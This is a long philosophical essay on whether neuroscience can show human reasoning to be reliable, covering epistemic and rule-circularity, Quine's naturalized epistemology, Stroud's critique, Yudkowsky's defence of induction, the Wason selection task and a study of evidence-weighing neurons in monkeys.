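# Can Neuroscience Show That Our Reasoning Is Reliable? The Circularity Objection

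## The objection and the kinds of circular argument

Cognitive neuroscience studies the brain processes behind thinking. Researchers record brain activity while people solve logic puzzles, estimate odds or judge what they see, and they model how networks of neurons could carry out the steps. Because people reason with their brains, it is natural to hope that a good enough account of the brain would settle the old philosophical question of whether human reasoning deserves trust.

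The circularity objection is that no neuroscientific account could settle whether our reasoning is reliable. A neuroscientist needs logic to design an experiment, statistics to interpret the data and eyesight to read the instruments. If reasoning were unreliable, neuroscience would be too, and we could not trust its findings about reasoning. Philosophers have long raised the same objection to arguments defending the senses, memory and reason. It applies to anything used to test itself, such as a car's fuel gauge checked against its own reading or a language model that describes its own workings.

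"Reliable" needs pinning down first. The American philosopher William Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, counts a source of belief as reliable if it tends to produce true beliefs in the kinds of situation in which it normally works. This is a tendency, and a past score is only evidence of it. Nor does it cover outlandish situations, such as a world run by a deceiving demon. To vindicate a source is to give good reason to believe that it is reliable in this sense. The objection then runs:

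1. Neuroscience is supposed to show that human reasoning is reliable.
2. Neuroscientists reach their findings by reasoning.
3. Anyone who accepts those findings presupposes that reasoning is reliable.
4. So the findings cannot establish that reasoning is reliable.

The conclusion is only that the findings of neuroscience could never show that our reasoning is reliable. Our reasoning may still be perfectly reliable, and every one of those findings may be true.

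Step 2 is hard to dispute. The objection depends mostly on what "presupposes" means in step 3. It could mean that nobody is entitled to the findings without first having good reason to think reasoning reliable, or merely that people who accept the findings act as though it were. The objection is very strong on the first reading but may have little force on the second.

In *Global Evolutionary Arguments*, the philosopher Diego Machuca considers the argument that natural selection must have given humans trustworthy minds. He finds that it relies on the thinker's own faculties twice, first to establish the evolutionary premises and then to infer the conclusion from them. An argument from neuroscience relies on reasoning at the same two points. Even if an oracle handed over a complete and correct theory of the brain, so that nobody had to reason their way to it, someone would still have to infer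 from the theory that reasoning is reliable.

### Asking a man whether he is honest

The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid made the objection with an analogy in the eighteenth century. If a man's honesty were in doubt, it would be ridiculous to settle the question by asking him whether he is honest. Reid thought it just as absurd to use any kind of reasoning to prove that reason does not deceive us. Even a mathematical proof would not help, because a person has to trust his faculties to judge the proof.

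Reid was responding to René Descartes, who had raised the possibility that a malignant being gave him his faculties to deceive him. Descartes tried to remove this doubt by proving that a God exists who is no deceiver, and concluded that the faculties God gave him are trustworthy. Reid replied that if our faculties are deceptive, they can mislead us in this proof too. If we can trust them in the proof without first showing that they are reliable, he saw no reason not to trust them everywhere else.

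Reid still trusted reason. He listed the trustworthiness of the natural faculties as the seventh of twelve first principles, truths that people accept without proof and cannot help accepting. *Reid's First Principle #7* (2020) argues that this principle has a special place in the list because it is perfectly general and, unlike the six before it, is a claim about knowledge.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains the problem with asking the man whether he is honest. An honest man and a liar would both say yes, so the answer carries no information.

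That diagnosis also shows the limits of the comparison. It fits a source that gives only a verdict on its own reliability better than one that must make many specific claims. For example, a liar who is asked where he was on Tuesday, and asked again a week later, may contradict himself and so provide evidence against himself, even if there is no other evidence.

### Logical, epistemic and rule-circularity

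In Alston's general account, an argument is circular when the person making it assumes the conclusion while trying to prove it. The crudest kind, which Alston calls logical circularity, includes the conclusion among the premises, as in "Reasoning is reliable; therefore reasoning is reliable."

The argument "p, therefore p" is logically valid. An argument is valid when its premises cannot be true while its conclusion is false, and no claim can be both true and false. But validity only concerns how the statements are related, not whether anybody has grounds for the premises. A proof is supposed to take people from something they have grounds for to something they did not yet have grounds for. "p, therefore p" cannot do this because its premise and conclusion are the same.

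The border of this category is less sharp than it seems. Fulmer (2024), in *Is Validity Circular?*, discusses an old worry, found in John Stuart Mill and with forerunners in antiquity, that the definition of validity makes every valid argument circular. Fulmer concludes that the worry contains a real puzzle, because it is difficult to define "valid" and "has its conclusion among its premises" so that an argument can be the first without the second. Machuca illustrates the difficulty with this example: Superman can fly; Clark Kent is Superman; therefore Clark Kent can fly. If the two names only refer to a man, the conclusion repeats the first premise. Yet a colleague of Kent's who didn't know he was Superman would learn something from it.

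Epistemic circularity is harder to spot. An argument is epistemically circular when its premises come from the source whose reliability it is meant to support, so that anyone who relies on the premises is already treating the source as reliable. In Alston's example, someone looks out of the kitchen window and forms the belief that there is a goldfinch outside, and a second person checks by looking too. If the same kind of check on a large and carefully chosen sample of beliefs found that 97 percent were true, that would seem to be good evidence that sense perception is reliable. The premises are all about things like goldfinches and trees, and none of them states the conclusion. But every check depended on somebody looking. A camera would not help, since somebody has to look at the photograph. Even a science of ecology advanced enough to predict the goldfinch would rest on earlier observations.

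According to Alston, the argument assumes its conclusion in practice. The person with the score sheet may never have thought "my senses are reliable", but proceeds as if it were true, and would have to appeal to it if a critic kept asking why anyone should believe the premises. The circularity comes from the human situation rather than the form of the argument, since creatures with some other way of finding out about goldfinches could use the same premises without circularity.

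Alston calls a source "basic" if every otherwise good argument for its reliability has to use premises from that source. He finds it plausible that perception, memory, introspection, and deductive and inductive reasoning are basic, though he does not claim to have proved it. If he is right about reasoning, anyone who tried to show that reasoning is reliable, including theologians, evolutionary biologists and logicians, would face the same circularity as the neuroscientist.

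In rule-circularity the trouble lies in the step from premises to conclusion. Take modus ponens, the rule that lets one conclude "Q" from "P" and "if P then Q". A logician might defend it with a truth table, a list of every way in which P and Q can be true or false:

- If no row of the table makes the premises true and the conclusion false, modus ponens is valid.
- No row does.
- Therefore modus ponens is valid.

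Neither premise states that modus ponens is valid, but the conclusion follows from them by modus ponens. Some philosophers think such proofs can still have value.

Using neuroscience to show that reasoning is reliable risks both of these faults. The argument is epistemically circular because researchers relied on reasoning to obtain the data, and it is rule-circular if its final inference follows one of the rules it is meant to support. Machuca calls both epistemic circularity, which is reasonable when the target is the human mind as a whole. For narrower targets, it is useful to distinguish them because they have different remedies. Evidence from another source can remove epistemic circularity, but removing rule-circularity requires a different rule.

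### Begging the question

People often use "circular" and "question-begging" as synonyms. In the sense Machuca prefers, someone begs the question by taking a disputed claim for granted, and deserves criticism for doing so. If a theist and an atheist are debating whether God exists, either of them begs the question by simply assuming an answer. Philosophers disagree about what kind of fault this is. Few now regard it as an error of logic. Some consider it a breach of the rules of debate, and others a failure to provide any justification. A logic course at Lander University distinguishes the two terms by treating circularity as a failure to provide knowledge and question-begging as a failure in a dialogue.

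The difference is whether the fault depends on the audience. A geologist who dates a rock by radioactive decay begs the question against a critic who denies that decay rates are constant. The same argument gives colleagues who accept constant decay rates a reason to believe something new. "Reasoning is reliable; therefore reasoning is reliable" gives nobody a reason to believe its conclusion, even when nobody disputes it.

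A neuroscientific defence of reasoning plainly begs the question against someone who doubts all reasoning. But so would any other argument, including the doubter's own, so the objection is not specific to neuroscience. The more interesting audience is a person who already relies on reasoning and wonders whether anything can be said in its favour. Alston holds that an epistemically circular argument can be of some use to this person, though it could never rationally persuade someone who truly rejected the source of belief being defended.

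Michael Bergmann, whose position Machuca discusses, draws the line in a similar place. Tom has met a skeptical argument and now seriously doubts his senses, so evidence from his senses cannot restore his confidence. Becky has no such doubts and is only curious about how she came to trust her senses. Bergmann considers the circularity malignant in Tom's case and benign in Becky's, provided that Becky is right not to doubt. Machuca replies that if Becky has no good reason to doubt, then neither does Tom, who has just fallen for a bad argument, and that if Tom's doubts are well founded, Becky's lack of doubt is no evidence against them. This seems correct, and it shifts the issue from how people feel about a source to whether there are real grounds for suspecting it.

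### The problem of the criterion

Could one avoid all this by insisting that a source prove itself before anyone relies on it? Ancient skeptics had already seen where that leads. The puzzle, known as "the wheel", comes from Sextus Empiricus, who according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus* (2014) probably lived in the second or third century CE. Michel de Montaigne revived it in the sixteenth century. Applied to sources of belief, it consists of two demands:

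- To know that a belief from some source is true, one must first know that the source is reliable.
- To know that the source is reliable, one must first know that some of its beliefs are true.

Each demand sounds sensible, but together they make it impossible to start. Using a second source to check the first only postpones the problem, because the second must be shown to be reliable too. The number of sources is finite, so the chain eventually returns to one already used. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a thinker who makes these demands to escape epistemic circularity ends up in a logical circle, which is worse. This is a serious problem for the strong reading of step 3. If nobody may use reasoning before proving it reliable, we must give up chemistry and arithmetic along with neuroscience.

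The philosopher Roderick Chisholm (1982), in *The Problem of the Criterion*, compares sorting good beliefs from bad ones to sorting apples. Anyone who has a method for telling good apples from bad can sort the pile, and anyone who already knows which apples are good can work out a method. With beliefs, it is not clear that anyone starts with either. Chisholm sees three ways to respond. "Methodists" start from a general test, as John Locke did when he required beliefs to derive from sense experience. "Particularists" start from particular things they take themselves to know, such as "this is a hand", and work out their tests from those; Chisholm counts Reid among them. Skeptics hold that neither starting point is legitimate.

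Chisholm sides with the particularists. He objects that a sweeping test adopted at the outset seems arbitrary, and that Locke's test, as David Hume developed it, rejects most good beliefs along with the bad. Yet he admits that his own position begs the question. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* explains that methodism and skepticism do too, since even skepticism assumes that neither question can be answered before the other. Brain researchers face the same choice, and either way they start with assumptions about good reasoning. Some might score their volunteers' answers against the rules of logic, as a methodist would. Others might begin with inferences that seem obviously right and ask what the brain does during them.

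### Could the check have failed?

If every inquiry starts from something unproved, the discovery of a circle cannot be enough to condemn an argument. The philosopher of science John Norton, in *Circularity*, calls it a starting point and puts the burden on the critic to show that this particular circle does harm. Philosophers call a circle vicious if it stops an argument from supporting its conclusion, and benign if it does not. (Norton himself keeps "vicious" for circles that end in contradiction.)

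Accepting every circular argument would be equally mistaken. In a later work quoted by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alston points out that a believer in crystal balls can also argue that if crystal gazing is reliable, its own record will show that it is. People ask about reliability to tell which sources deserve trust, and a defence available to every source cannot help them do that.

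Asking a man whether he is honest is a no-lose test, because he passes it whether or not he is honest. Reid describes a better kind of test. A mathematician has found what looks like an important proof, but worries that the thrill of discovery has made him overlook a false step. He gives the proof to a competent friend, whose verdict rightly raises or lowers his confidence. The friend is still using reasoning to check reasoning, but he did not feel the thrill and might well find the mistake. His check is independent because it does not share the faults under suspicion.

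Independence comes in degrees, since a friend from the same school may have the same blind spots. Independent checks also can't help a person who doubts all reasoning at once, because judging whether a check is independent takes reasoning. Everyone else can usefully ask whether a check, such as a brain study, a fuel gauge or a language model's account of itself, could have come out against the thing it was checking.

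## The claim that epistemology depends on neuroscience

People reason with their brains, and some conclude that the study of reasoning must therefore depend on the study of the brain. Users of LessWrong, an online forum about rationality, debated this inference in the comments on Luke Muehlhauser's post *Philosophy: A Diseased Discipline* (2011). Muehlhauser complains that philosophers treat intuition as their main tool while knowing almost nothing about how brains produce it. He argues that people who don't know how a tool works will use it poorly, so philosophers should study cognitive science and learn to see their intuitions as the output of mental algorithms.

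### "Downstream of neuroscience"

One commenter thought the point applied to much more than intuitions. The brain also produces logic, probability and theorising, so epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, is "downstream of neuroscience". The commenter may have been drawing out a consequence of the post without endorsing it. The commenter also complained that LessWrong's users accept science without first making sure it has a firm foundation.

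A second commenter replied that a merely causal link between brains and thoughts has no bearing on epistemology. For the claim to matter to epistemology, "downstream" would have to mean that neuroscience justifies logic and probability. The commenter raised two difficulties with that reading. The first is that Euclid knew a great deal about geometry, and Thomas Bayes, in the eighteenth century, knew a great deal about probability, though neither knew how neurons produce an inference. If mathematics needed support from neuroscience, it was unjustified for nearly all of its history. The second is the circularity objection. Neuroscientists already rely on statistics and deduction, so using their findings to justify those methods would be circular.

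A pocket calculator illustrates the difference between causal and justificatory dependence. The answer it displays for 7 × 8 depends on its circuits, but nobody proves that 7 × 8 is 56 by describing the circuits.

The reply goes too far, however, in treating causes as irrelevant. Someone who learns that the calculator has a faulty chip should stop relying on its answers, even though 56 may be correct. Philosophers call this an undercutting defeater, a reason that removes the basis for a belief without being evidence that the belief is false. Neuroscience could supply such defeaters for beliefs that it could never have justified.

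Euclid's case also needs some care. Sosna (2021), in *Epistemic circularity and non-inferential justification*, describes a common kind of theory on which a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, whether or not the believer has checked the process. On such a theory, Euclid's geometry did depend on his brain's being reliable, but he didn't have to know that it was. The slogan therefore runs together three claims:

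- **Brains do the reasoning.** This is true, but it doesn't tell us which beliefs are justified.
- **Reasoning justifies beliefs only if the brain processes behind it are reliable.** Philosophers disagree about this, but it is compatible with Euclid's knowing geometry.
- **Reasoning justifies beliefs only if neuroscience has shown those processes to be reliable.** This would make neuroscience the foundation of logic, and both of the second commenter's difficulties count against it.

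### Quine's change of project

In *Epistemology Naturalized* (1969), the American philosopher W. V. Quine made a much better case for placing epistemology inside science. He began with the project he wanted to give up, that of basing all knowledge of nature on sense experience. Its "doctrinal" part was to prove truths about the world from statements about experience, and its "conceptual" part was to translate talk of physical objects into talk of experience.

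Quine thought David Hume had shown that the proofs were impossible. Even a modest generalisation such as "dogs bark" covers more dogs than anyone has observed, so no list of observations entails it. The translations looked more promising. Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher of the Vienna Circle, came closest to providing them in 1928, with a scheme for constructing the physical world out of experiences using logic and set theory. It broke down when he tried to assign colours to points in space. *Quine's Argument from Despair* explains that we cannot tell from a single experience of red whether it is a hallucination. That depends on how it fits with other experiences, including later ones, so nobody can translate "there is red at this point" on its own.

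Quine saw this as an instance of a general principle, that most statements yield predictions only in combination with many others. If an eclipse does not occur when predicted, the error may be in the theory of the moon's orbit, the arithmetic or the clock. The failed prediction shows that at least one of the assumptions behind it is false, but not which one.

After both halves of the project had failed, Quine proposed to "settle for psychology". A human being receives patterns of light and other stimulation and eventually produces a description of a three-dimensional world with a history. Quine wanted scientists to study how people get from this "meager input" to such a "torrential output", which would make epistemology a branch of psychology.

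Quine agreed that anyone who wants to validate science defeats the purpose by using psychology to do it. But he thought this circularity was no longer a problem once philosophers stopped hoping to deduce science from observation and tried only to understand how the two are connected. For that purpose, they can use any information they have, including scientific information. Similarly, a linguist can write a grammar of English in English, because the grammar isn't supposed to prove that English makes sense.

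Quine borrowed an image from Otto Neurath, a member of the Vienna Circle, who compared scientists to sailors rebuilding their ship on the open sea. The sailors can't start again from the keel in a dry dock, so they have to stand on some planks while they replace others. Quine thought that philosophers, like scientists, have to rely on some of their beliefs while they revise others.

Even Quine, the best-known advocate of a scientific epistemology, did not think that brain science could be the foundation of reasoning. He said that his understanding of science would be no better than the science it described. In a later essay he suggested that natural selection might help explain why induction, reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones, works so well for human beings. He added that this explanation could not justify induction, because biologists rely on induction too.

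According to *Quine's Argument from Despair*, Jaegwon Kim and Harvey Siegel argued against Quine that losing the hope of certainty is no reason to stop asking which beliefs are justified. A philosopher could start from beliefs that have some initial credibility, without treating any of them as certain. *Traditional Epistemology and Epistemology Naturalized* reports Kim's further complaint that psychology can describe how people form beliefs but cannot determine how they should.

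Bredo Johnsen, in *How to Read "Epistemology Naturalized"* (2005), considers it a complete misreading to think Quine abandoned questions about how people should reason. According to *Naturalism and Rationality*, Quine came to regard these questions as a branch of engineering. Scientists can investigate which methods give people the reliable information they want.

This is a good answer for methods of prediction. Weather forecasters, for example, can compare two methods by waiting to see whether it rains. The answer is less helpful for logic. To find out which rules of inference lead from truths to falsehoods, researchers need to recognise when a set of claims is inconsistent, which already requires logic.

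### Stroud's criticism

Quine sometimes described his project as a change of subject, but he also said that he was continuing traditional epistemology. He said he could use science to answer the skeptic because skeptical doubts themselves come from science. For example, a stick in water looks bent, but people call this an illusion only because they already believe the stick is straight.

The philosopher Barry Stroud doubted that this helps. Stroud (1984), in *Naturalized Epistemology*, points out that a skeptic can borrow science in order to refute it:

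1. Either science gives us knowledge of the world or it does not.
2. If it does, we learn from it that our senses supply too little information to settle what the world is like.
3. But then we do not know what the world is like, so science does not give us knowledge after all.
4. Either way, we have no knowledge of the world.

This is a reductio ad absurdum, an argument that refutes a claim by assuming it and deriving its denial. Quine conceded that skeptics were entitled to argue in this way. Stroud replied that someone who accepts the conclusion cannot then use physiology to explain how knowledge is possible, because the argument has discarded physiology along with everything else. In Neurath's image of knowledge as a ship, the skeptic cuts away everything except the small part that stands for sense experience. The argument still counts against science even though the skeptic had to assume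 science to make it.

Stroud mainly objects to Quine's picture of knowledge as a large construction built on slight stimulation. A psychologist who studies a man looking at a tree can also look at the tree and find out whether his belief is true and whether the tree helped to cause it. Explaining his knowledge requires that connection between the belief and the tree. Suppose a man becomes convinced, correctly, that a jar contains 1,417 beans, though he has not counted them and nobody has told him the number. One could fully explain how he became convinced and how exactly 1,417 beans got into the jar, and the match between the two would still be a coincidence.

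Quine then asks the psychologist to accept that her own position is just like her subject's. In that case, she has constructed all her beliefs, including those about the tree and the man's eyes, from slight stimulation. She no longer has anything independent to compare them with, because looking at the tree again would only add to the construction.

Quine could drop the talk of evidence and trace only the causes of a belief, from light on the retina through nerve signals. Stroud had no objection to such research, but he pointed out that an event in a causal chain is only one of the causes of a later event, and so cannot be inadequate evidence for it. Whether evidence is adequate depends on how the truth of one claim bears on the truth of another. A purely causal account would therefore be good physiology, but it would not answer the philosophical question. This is a more careful version of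 what the second commenter said about causes and justification.

### Quine's answer

Quine had replied to an earlier version of this criticism in 1981. He said the skeptic was overreacting. Science has shown that the senses sometimes mislead us, but its predictions continue to succeed. If predictions started to fail and people began to do better by consulting their dreams, they would have grounds for doubting even that physical objects exist, and those doubts would still be scientific.

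In the same reply, as quoted in the blog post *Naturalised Epistemology* (2007), Quine added that a scientific theory's only claim about the world is that it is structured so that it produces the stimulations the theory leads us to expect. The post infers from this that a theory that correctly predicted every possible observation could not be mistaken in any other way.

Stroud was not persuaded that the skeptic overreacts. If someone cannot tell by looking whether a bird is a goldfinch or a canary, it is not an overreaction to say that she doesn't know it is a goldfinch. The skeptic's complaint is that many hypotheses fit all the data we could ever have, not that science will start to fail. Further successful predictions would only add to the data.

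*Quine's Argument from Despair* finds a stronger defence elsewhere in Quine's work. Skeptics assume that we have raw sense experience first and build science on it. But the idea that vision supplies only a flat image, for example, came from knowledge of the eye, whose surface is two-dimensional. The skeptics' idea of raw experience, which they hope to keep after setting science aside, therefore depends on science.

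This defence works against a skeptic who claims to judge science from outside it. It is weaker against a skeptic who argues by reductio, because that skeptic assumes the anatomy of the eye only for the sake of argument and is willing to give it up along with the rest of science. Stroud seems right that no science could answer a doubt about everything at once. But Quine's imagined run of failed predictions still shows that scientific methods could do badly by their own standards, so they could fail even when used to assess themselves.

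### Examining a mind with the same mind

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, accepts that his justifications go in a loop. In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008), he asks why he believes the sun will rise tomorrow. After pressing the question further, he answers that he expects the future to resemble the past because this policy has usually worked before.

He uses an urn example to show that evidence alone cannot get him out of the circle. Nine balls are drawn, three red and six white. Suppose first that every ball has the same fixed chance of being red, and that this chance was equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The probability that the next ball is red is then (3 + 1)/(9 + 2), or 4/11. Now suppose instead that the urn started with ten red balls and ten white ones. Seven of the eleven remaining balls are red, so the probability is 7/11. The same nine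 draws therefore make red less likely than white under the first assumption and more likely under the second.

Yudkowsky imagines minds that expect the future to be the opposite of the past. This method has always failed them, which they take as a reason to expect it to work next time. Their circular reasoning is as consistent as our use of induction to justify induction.

He nevertheless distinguishes between declaring that a basic assumption must be accepted without further examination and continuing to examine it with all the intelligence one has, even though that intelligence relies on the assumption. He sees no third option, since a person who handed the question to a computer would be using her own brain to decide to trust the computer. And no one could explain an argument to a listener that had no rules of inference to begin with, such as a rock.

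To show what he is not defending, Yudkowsky imagines a sheet of paper with two sentences on it. The first states that everything on the sheet is true, and the second that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. If believing the sheet were a way of learning about helium, people could discover the masses of atoms without observing the world. Nothing connects the sheet with helium atoms, so it could be right only by an extraordinary coincidence. Stroud's man with the beans is in the same position. Yudkowsky can at least describe a connection between brains and the world. Natural selection would have removed brains that were hopeless at learning from experience, though it also shaped them for life on the savanna, which is a reason to be wary of their mathematical reasoning.

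The sheet is logically circular because its first sentence states that the sheet is trustworthy. Yudkowsky's defence of induction is rule-circular, since he uses induction on its past successes and failures to decide whether to keep using it, but that record could have counted against induction. Believing the Bible because it calls itself the word of God is open to a similar test. Yudkowsky would take that claim more seriously if the book had contained the periodic table centuries before chemistry. It did not, and any error found in it also weakens its claim about itself.

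But this does not refute the view of minds that expect past patterns to reverse. Yudkowsky says that evolution would have eliminated such minds, but biologists learned about evolution by induction. He also admits that he has no formula for distinguishing an acceptable loop from a worthless one, and leaves the distinction to common sense. His essay is more convincing as advice that people who already reason tolerably well should exempt no assumption from criticism and should change any that fails.

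### Foundations and corrections

The circularity objection succeeds against the idea that neuroscience is the foundation of logic. If neuroscientists discovered exactly how neurons carry out modus ponens, they would know that people follow the rule and how they do it, but not that the rule is valid. They would already need to know that it is valid before they could say that the neurons were carrying out a correct inference. Neurons that carried out a fallacy might look just as orderly under the microscope. The standard for judging reasoning right or wrong has to come from logic or probability theory.

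To correct one piece of reasoning, a person must trust some other reasoning, but need not first prove that reasoning as a whole is reliable. Psychologists have used logic to catch people making logical mistakes in a card puzzle called the Wason selection task, and neuroscientists have used statistics to find errors in the statistics of brain imaging. The second commenter on LessWrong welcomed research of this kind, but pointed out that the psychologists had to know the right answers in advance.

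Even when nobody knows the right answer, findings about the brain can serve as undercutting defeaters. If researchers learned that a feeling of obviousness came from a process that produces it for true and false claims alike, people would have reason to stop relying on that feeling, though they would still have to work out what to believe instead.

Muehlhauser mostly asks for corrections in his post, so the circularity objection does not apply to his main advice. Philosophers who rely on intuitions have good reason to find out when intuitions go wrong. But Muehlhauser also calls cognitive science "essential" to philosophy because, he argues, people use a tool poorly if they don't know how it works. Euclid is a counterexample to that general claim, since he reasoned extremely well without knowing how his brain worked.

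## Experiments that score human and animal reasoning

Before psychologists can test how well people reason, they need a norm, such as a rule of logic or probability, to determine which answers are right. People's choices alone don't show this. The selection task, a card puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1966, has raised more doubts about human rationality than any other experiment. Its results look very different when researchers judge them by a different norm.

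### The four cards

Four cards lie on a table, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The sides facing up show A, K, 2 and 7. The experimenter states a rule, "If there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other", and asks which cards the participant must turn over to find out whether the rule is true.

The standard answer is the A and the 7. Only a card with a vowel on one side and an odd number on the other would break the rule, and only these two could be such a card. The K does not matter because the rule does not cover consonants. The 2 does not matter because any letter on its back would be consistent with the rule.

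*A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection* (Oaksford and Chater, 1994) gives the usual pattern of answers. About 46 percent of people choose the A and the 2, 33 percent choose only the A, and 4 percent choose the A and the 7. Similarly, the American philosopher Stephen Stich reports in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* (1985) that five of 128 university students got the right answer. People do much better with some everyday rules. When the cards were envelopes and the rule was that a sealed envelope must have a fivepenny stamp, 22 of 24 people answered correctly.

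The marking scheme comes from logic and from the philosopher Karl Popper's view of science. Popper held that observations can refute a general law but never confirm it, so scientists should look only for counterexamples. The participants' answers could not have changed this scheme. If all 128 students had chosen the A and the 2, the psychologists would have concluded that all 128 were wrong.

The psychologists used their own reasoning to work out the right answer. They are confident in it because they went through the four cards one at a time, which anyone can repeat. Since the students could have passed, the experiment does test their reasoning, but it does not test the logic used to mark them.

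### Rescoring the common answer

Oaksford and Chater thought that psychologists had judged people's reasoning by an outdated philosophy of science. They proposed a probabilistic norm instead, under which people should collect the evidence they expect to reduce their uncertainty the most.

They give the example of testing whether eating tripe makes people sick. You could question someone who has eaten tripe, someone who hasn't, someone who feels sick or someone who feels well. These correspond to the A, the K, the 2 and the 7. Asking the sick person what she ate seems sensible, but it is a mistake by Wason's marking.

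To make this exact, Oaksford and Chater compare the hypothesis that everyone who eats tripe gets sick with the hypothesis that tripe and sickness are unrelated. They measure uncertainty in bits, using the formula −Σ P log₂ P, where P is the probability of each hypothesis. Two equally likely hypotheses give an uncertainty of one bit, and certainty gives zero. The expected information gain from a question is the present uncertainty minus the average uncertainty after the answer, weighted by the probability of each possible answer.

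Suppose that the two hypotheses are equally likely, that one person in ten eats tripe, and that one in ten of the others feels sick anyway. If tripe always causes sickness, then out of 100 people, ten are sick from tripe and nine for other reasons, so a sick person has a 53 percent chance of having eaten tripe. If tripe and sickness are unrelated, the chance is 10 percent. Hearing that a sick person ate tripe therefore raises the probability of the tripe hypothesis from 50 to 84 percent, and hearing that she didn't eat it lowers the probability to 34 percent. The expected information gain from asking her is 0.16 bits.

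The person who feels well could refute the hypothesis by saying they had eaten tripe, but there is only a 5 percent chance of that. Otherwise, their answer raises the probability of the hypothesis from 50 to 53 percent, so the expected information gain from asking them is only 0.05 bits.

The table gives the gain for all four questions. It also shows what happens if half of all people eat tripe and half of the others feel sick anyway. The last column gives the share of people who chose each card in the studies Oaksford and Chater collected, which covered 845 people in 34 versions of the task.

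| Person questioned | Card | Gain if one in ten | Gain if one in two | Share choosing the card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ate tripe | A | 0.76 | 0.31 | 89% |
| Feels sick | 2 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 62% |
| Feels well | 7 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 25% |
| Avoided tripe | K | 0 | 0 | 16% |

When tripe eating and sickness are rare, the order of the gains matches the order of people's choices. Oaksford and Chater found the same order when they averaged over a range of low rates. They needed no new data to reinterpret a notorious failure of reasoning as a sensible choice of evidence.

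This verdict depends on the assumption that the properties are rare, as well as on the norm. When tripe eating and sickness are common, the same mathematics makes the A and the 7 the best cards to turn, as Wason held. Oaksford and Chater recognise that the match with people's choices shows only that their model describes the choices well. Whether the choices are rational depends on whether the properties people usually reason about really are rare. They argue that most words for properties apply to few things, but testing this would require a survey of the world outside the laboratory. They also used conventional statistical tests to check the model's fit to the data, although the model itself relies on a rival, Bayesian approach to evidence. So their method, like Wason's, relied on a standard that the participants' choices did not test.

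The consequences of a mistake can also change the right answer. In an experiment by K. N. Kirby, which Oaksford and Chater discuss, people imagined looking for underage drinkers in a bar. When one card showed a four-year-old, 71 percent chose to check what the child was drinking. This fell to 39 percent when the instructions warned that they could be fired for checking an innocent customer, and rose to 80 percent when they could be fired for missing a guilty one. By logic alone, the card needs checking in all three cases, since a four-year-old with a beer would break the rule. But it makes sense to check less often when a violation is unlikely and the penalty for a needless check is high.

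### What the rescoring leaves unexplained

The probabilistic defence fits some wordings of the task better than others. In a version Stich describes, the experimenter asks whether the rule is true "for these cards" and which hidden parts one must see to answer "decisively". The cards are then not a sample from a larger population, so the equivalent of the 2 cannot help to settle the question, however rare vowels and even numbers may be. People who choose it may be giving a good answer to a more general question, but they are still mistaken about the task.

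Some participants are even harder to defend. After they said that they needed to see only one card, the experimenter asked them to uncover a second, which broke the rule. Many agreed that the second card made the rule false but still insisted that they had needed to see only the first. Oaksford and Chater say that their model can account for how people's choices change in experiments of this kind. But these participants contradicted themselves, and an experimenter needs very little logic to see that.

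Other psychologists objected to the rescoring itself. *Rational explanation of the selection task* (1996), which defends the model, reports that Jonathan Evans and David Over considered the model's norm incorrect, and that Donald Laming argued that a correct probabilistic analysis agrees with logic. It replies that an equivalent measure meets the objection about norms and that the original assumptions were reasonable. A later review, *Optimal data selection*, revises the model and maintains that some version of it still explains the task best.

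In *The Wason Selection Task*, Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird (2017) analysed hundreds of experiments and found that whether people choose one card depends on which others they choose. This counts against many of the 15 theories they considered, because those theories treat each choice as independent. They favoured one of the remaining theories, which Wason had helped to develop, that people tend to overlook possible counterexamples. Kellen and Klauer, in a critique excerpted in *Ragni and Johnson-Laird ask* (2020), objected that the favoured model often fails to fit the data and that psychologists are still far from narrowing down the theories.

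Better data could settle the part of this dispute about how people choose cards. But psychologists could agree completely on that and still disagree about whether to score the result as a pass or a fail.

### Monkeys that add up evidence

Neuroscientists can look for the calculation itself in the brain. For *Probabilistic reasoning by neurons*, Yang and Shadlen (2007) trained two rhesus monkeys to choose between a red target and a green one. On each trial, four shapes, drawn at random from a set of ten, appeared on a screen at half-second intervals. The monkey then looked at one of the targets, and a computer determined whether it would get a drink.

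The researchers had given each shape a weight. Eight of the shapes had weights of plus or minus 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, with positive numbers favouring red and negative numbers favouring green. The other two were trump shapes, which guaranteed that one colour would pay unless both kinds appeared and cancelled out. The computer added up the four weights to get a total S, and made red the paying target with probability

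P(red) = 10^S / (1 + 10^S).

If the four shapes have weights of +0.9, −0.3, +0.5 and −0.7, they total 0.4. The odds in favour of red are then 10^0.4, or about 2.5 to 1, which is a probability of about 72 percent. The monkey should look at red to have the best chance of a drink, though green will be the rewarded choice on about 28 percent of such trials.

This total is also a log-likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing these shapes when red will be rewarded, divided by the probability of seeing them when green will be rewarded. Multiplying such ratios is equivalent to adding their logarithms. One unit on this logarithmic scale, called a ban, corresponds to a factor of ten in the likelihood ratio.

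After only one, two or three shapes, the evidence is roughly proportional to the total weight so far, but weaker. A shape with a weight of 0.9 provides only about 0.32 bans of evidence when it comes first, because the three unknown shapes that follow could still outweigh it.

The monkeys needed well over 100,000 training trials on the full task. By the time of the recordings, one chose the better target on more than 85 percent of trials and the other on about 75 percent. With 715 possible combinations of shapes, they could hardly have memorised the best response to each.

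Yang and Shadlen recorded 64 neurons in the lateral intraparietal area, a part of the parietal cortex that helps plan eye movements. Each neuron fires more when the monkey plans to look at a particular part of the screen. As the shapes appeared, the average firing rate rose and fell with the evidence for the target in that part. After the fourth shape, the rate changed by about 2.6 spikes per second for each ban. In the example above, a neuron whose target was red would fire about one spike per second faster than if the evidence were balanced. The researchers detected this small effect by averaging about 31,000 trials.

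The researchers randomly switched the positions of the red and green targets, so the same shapes sometimes counted for a neuron's target and sometimes against it. The firing followed the evidence, which suggests that the neurons were not just responding to the shapes themselves. The link with the evidence also remained, although weaker, after the researchers subtracted the effect of the final choice, which suggests that the neurons were not signalling only where the monkey was about to look.

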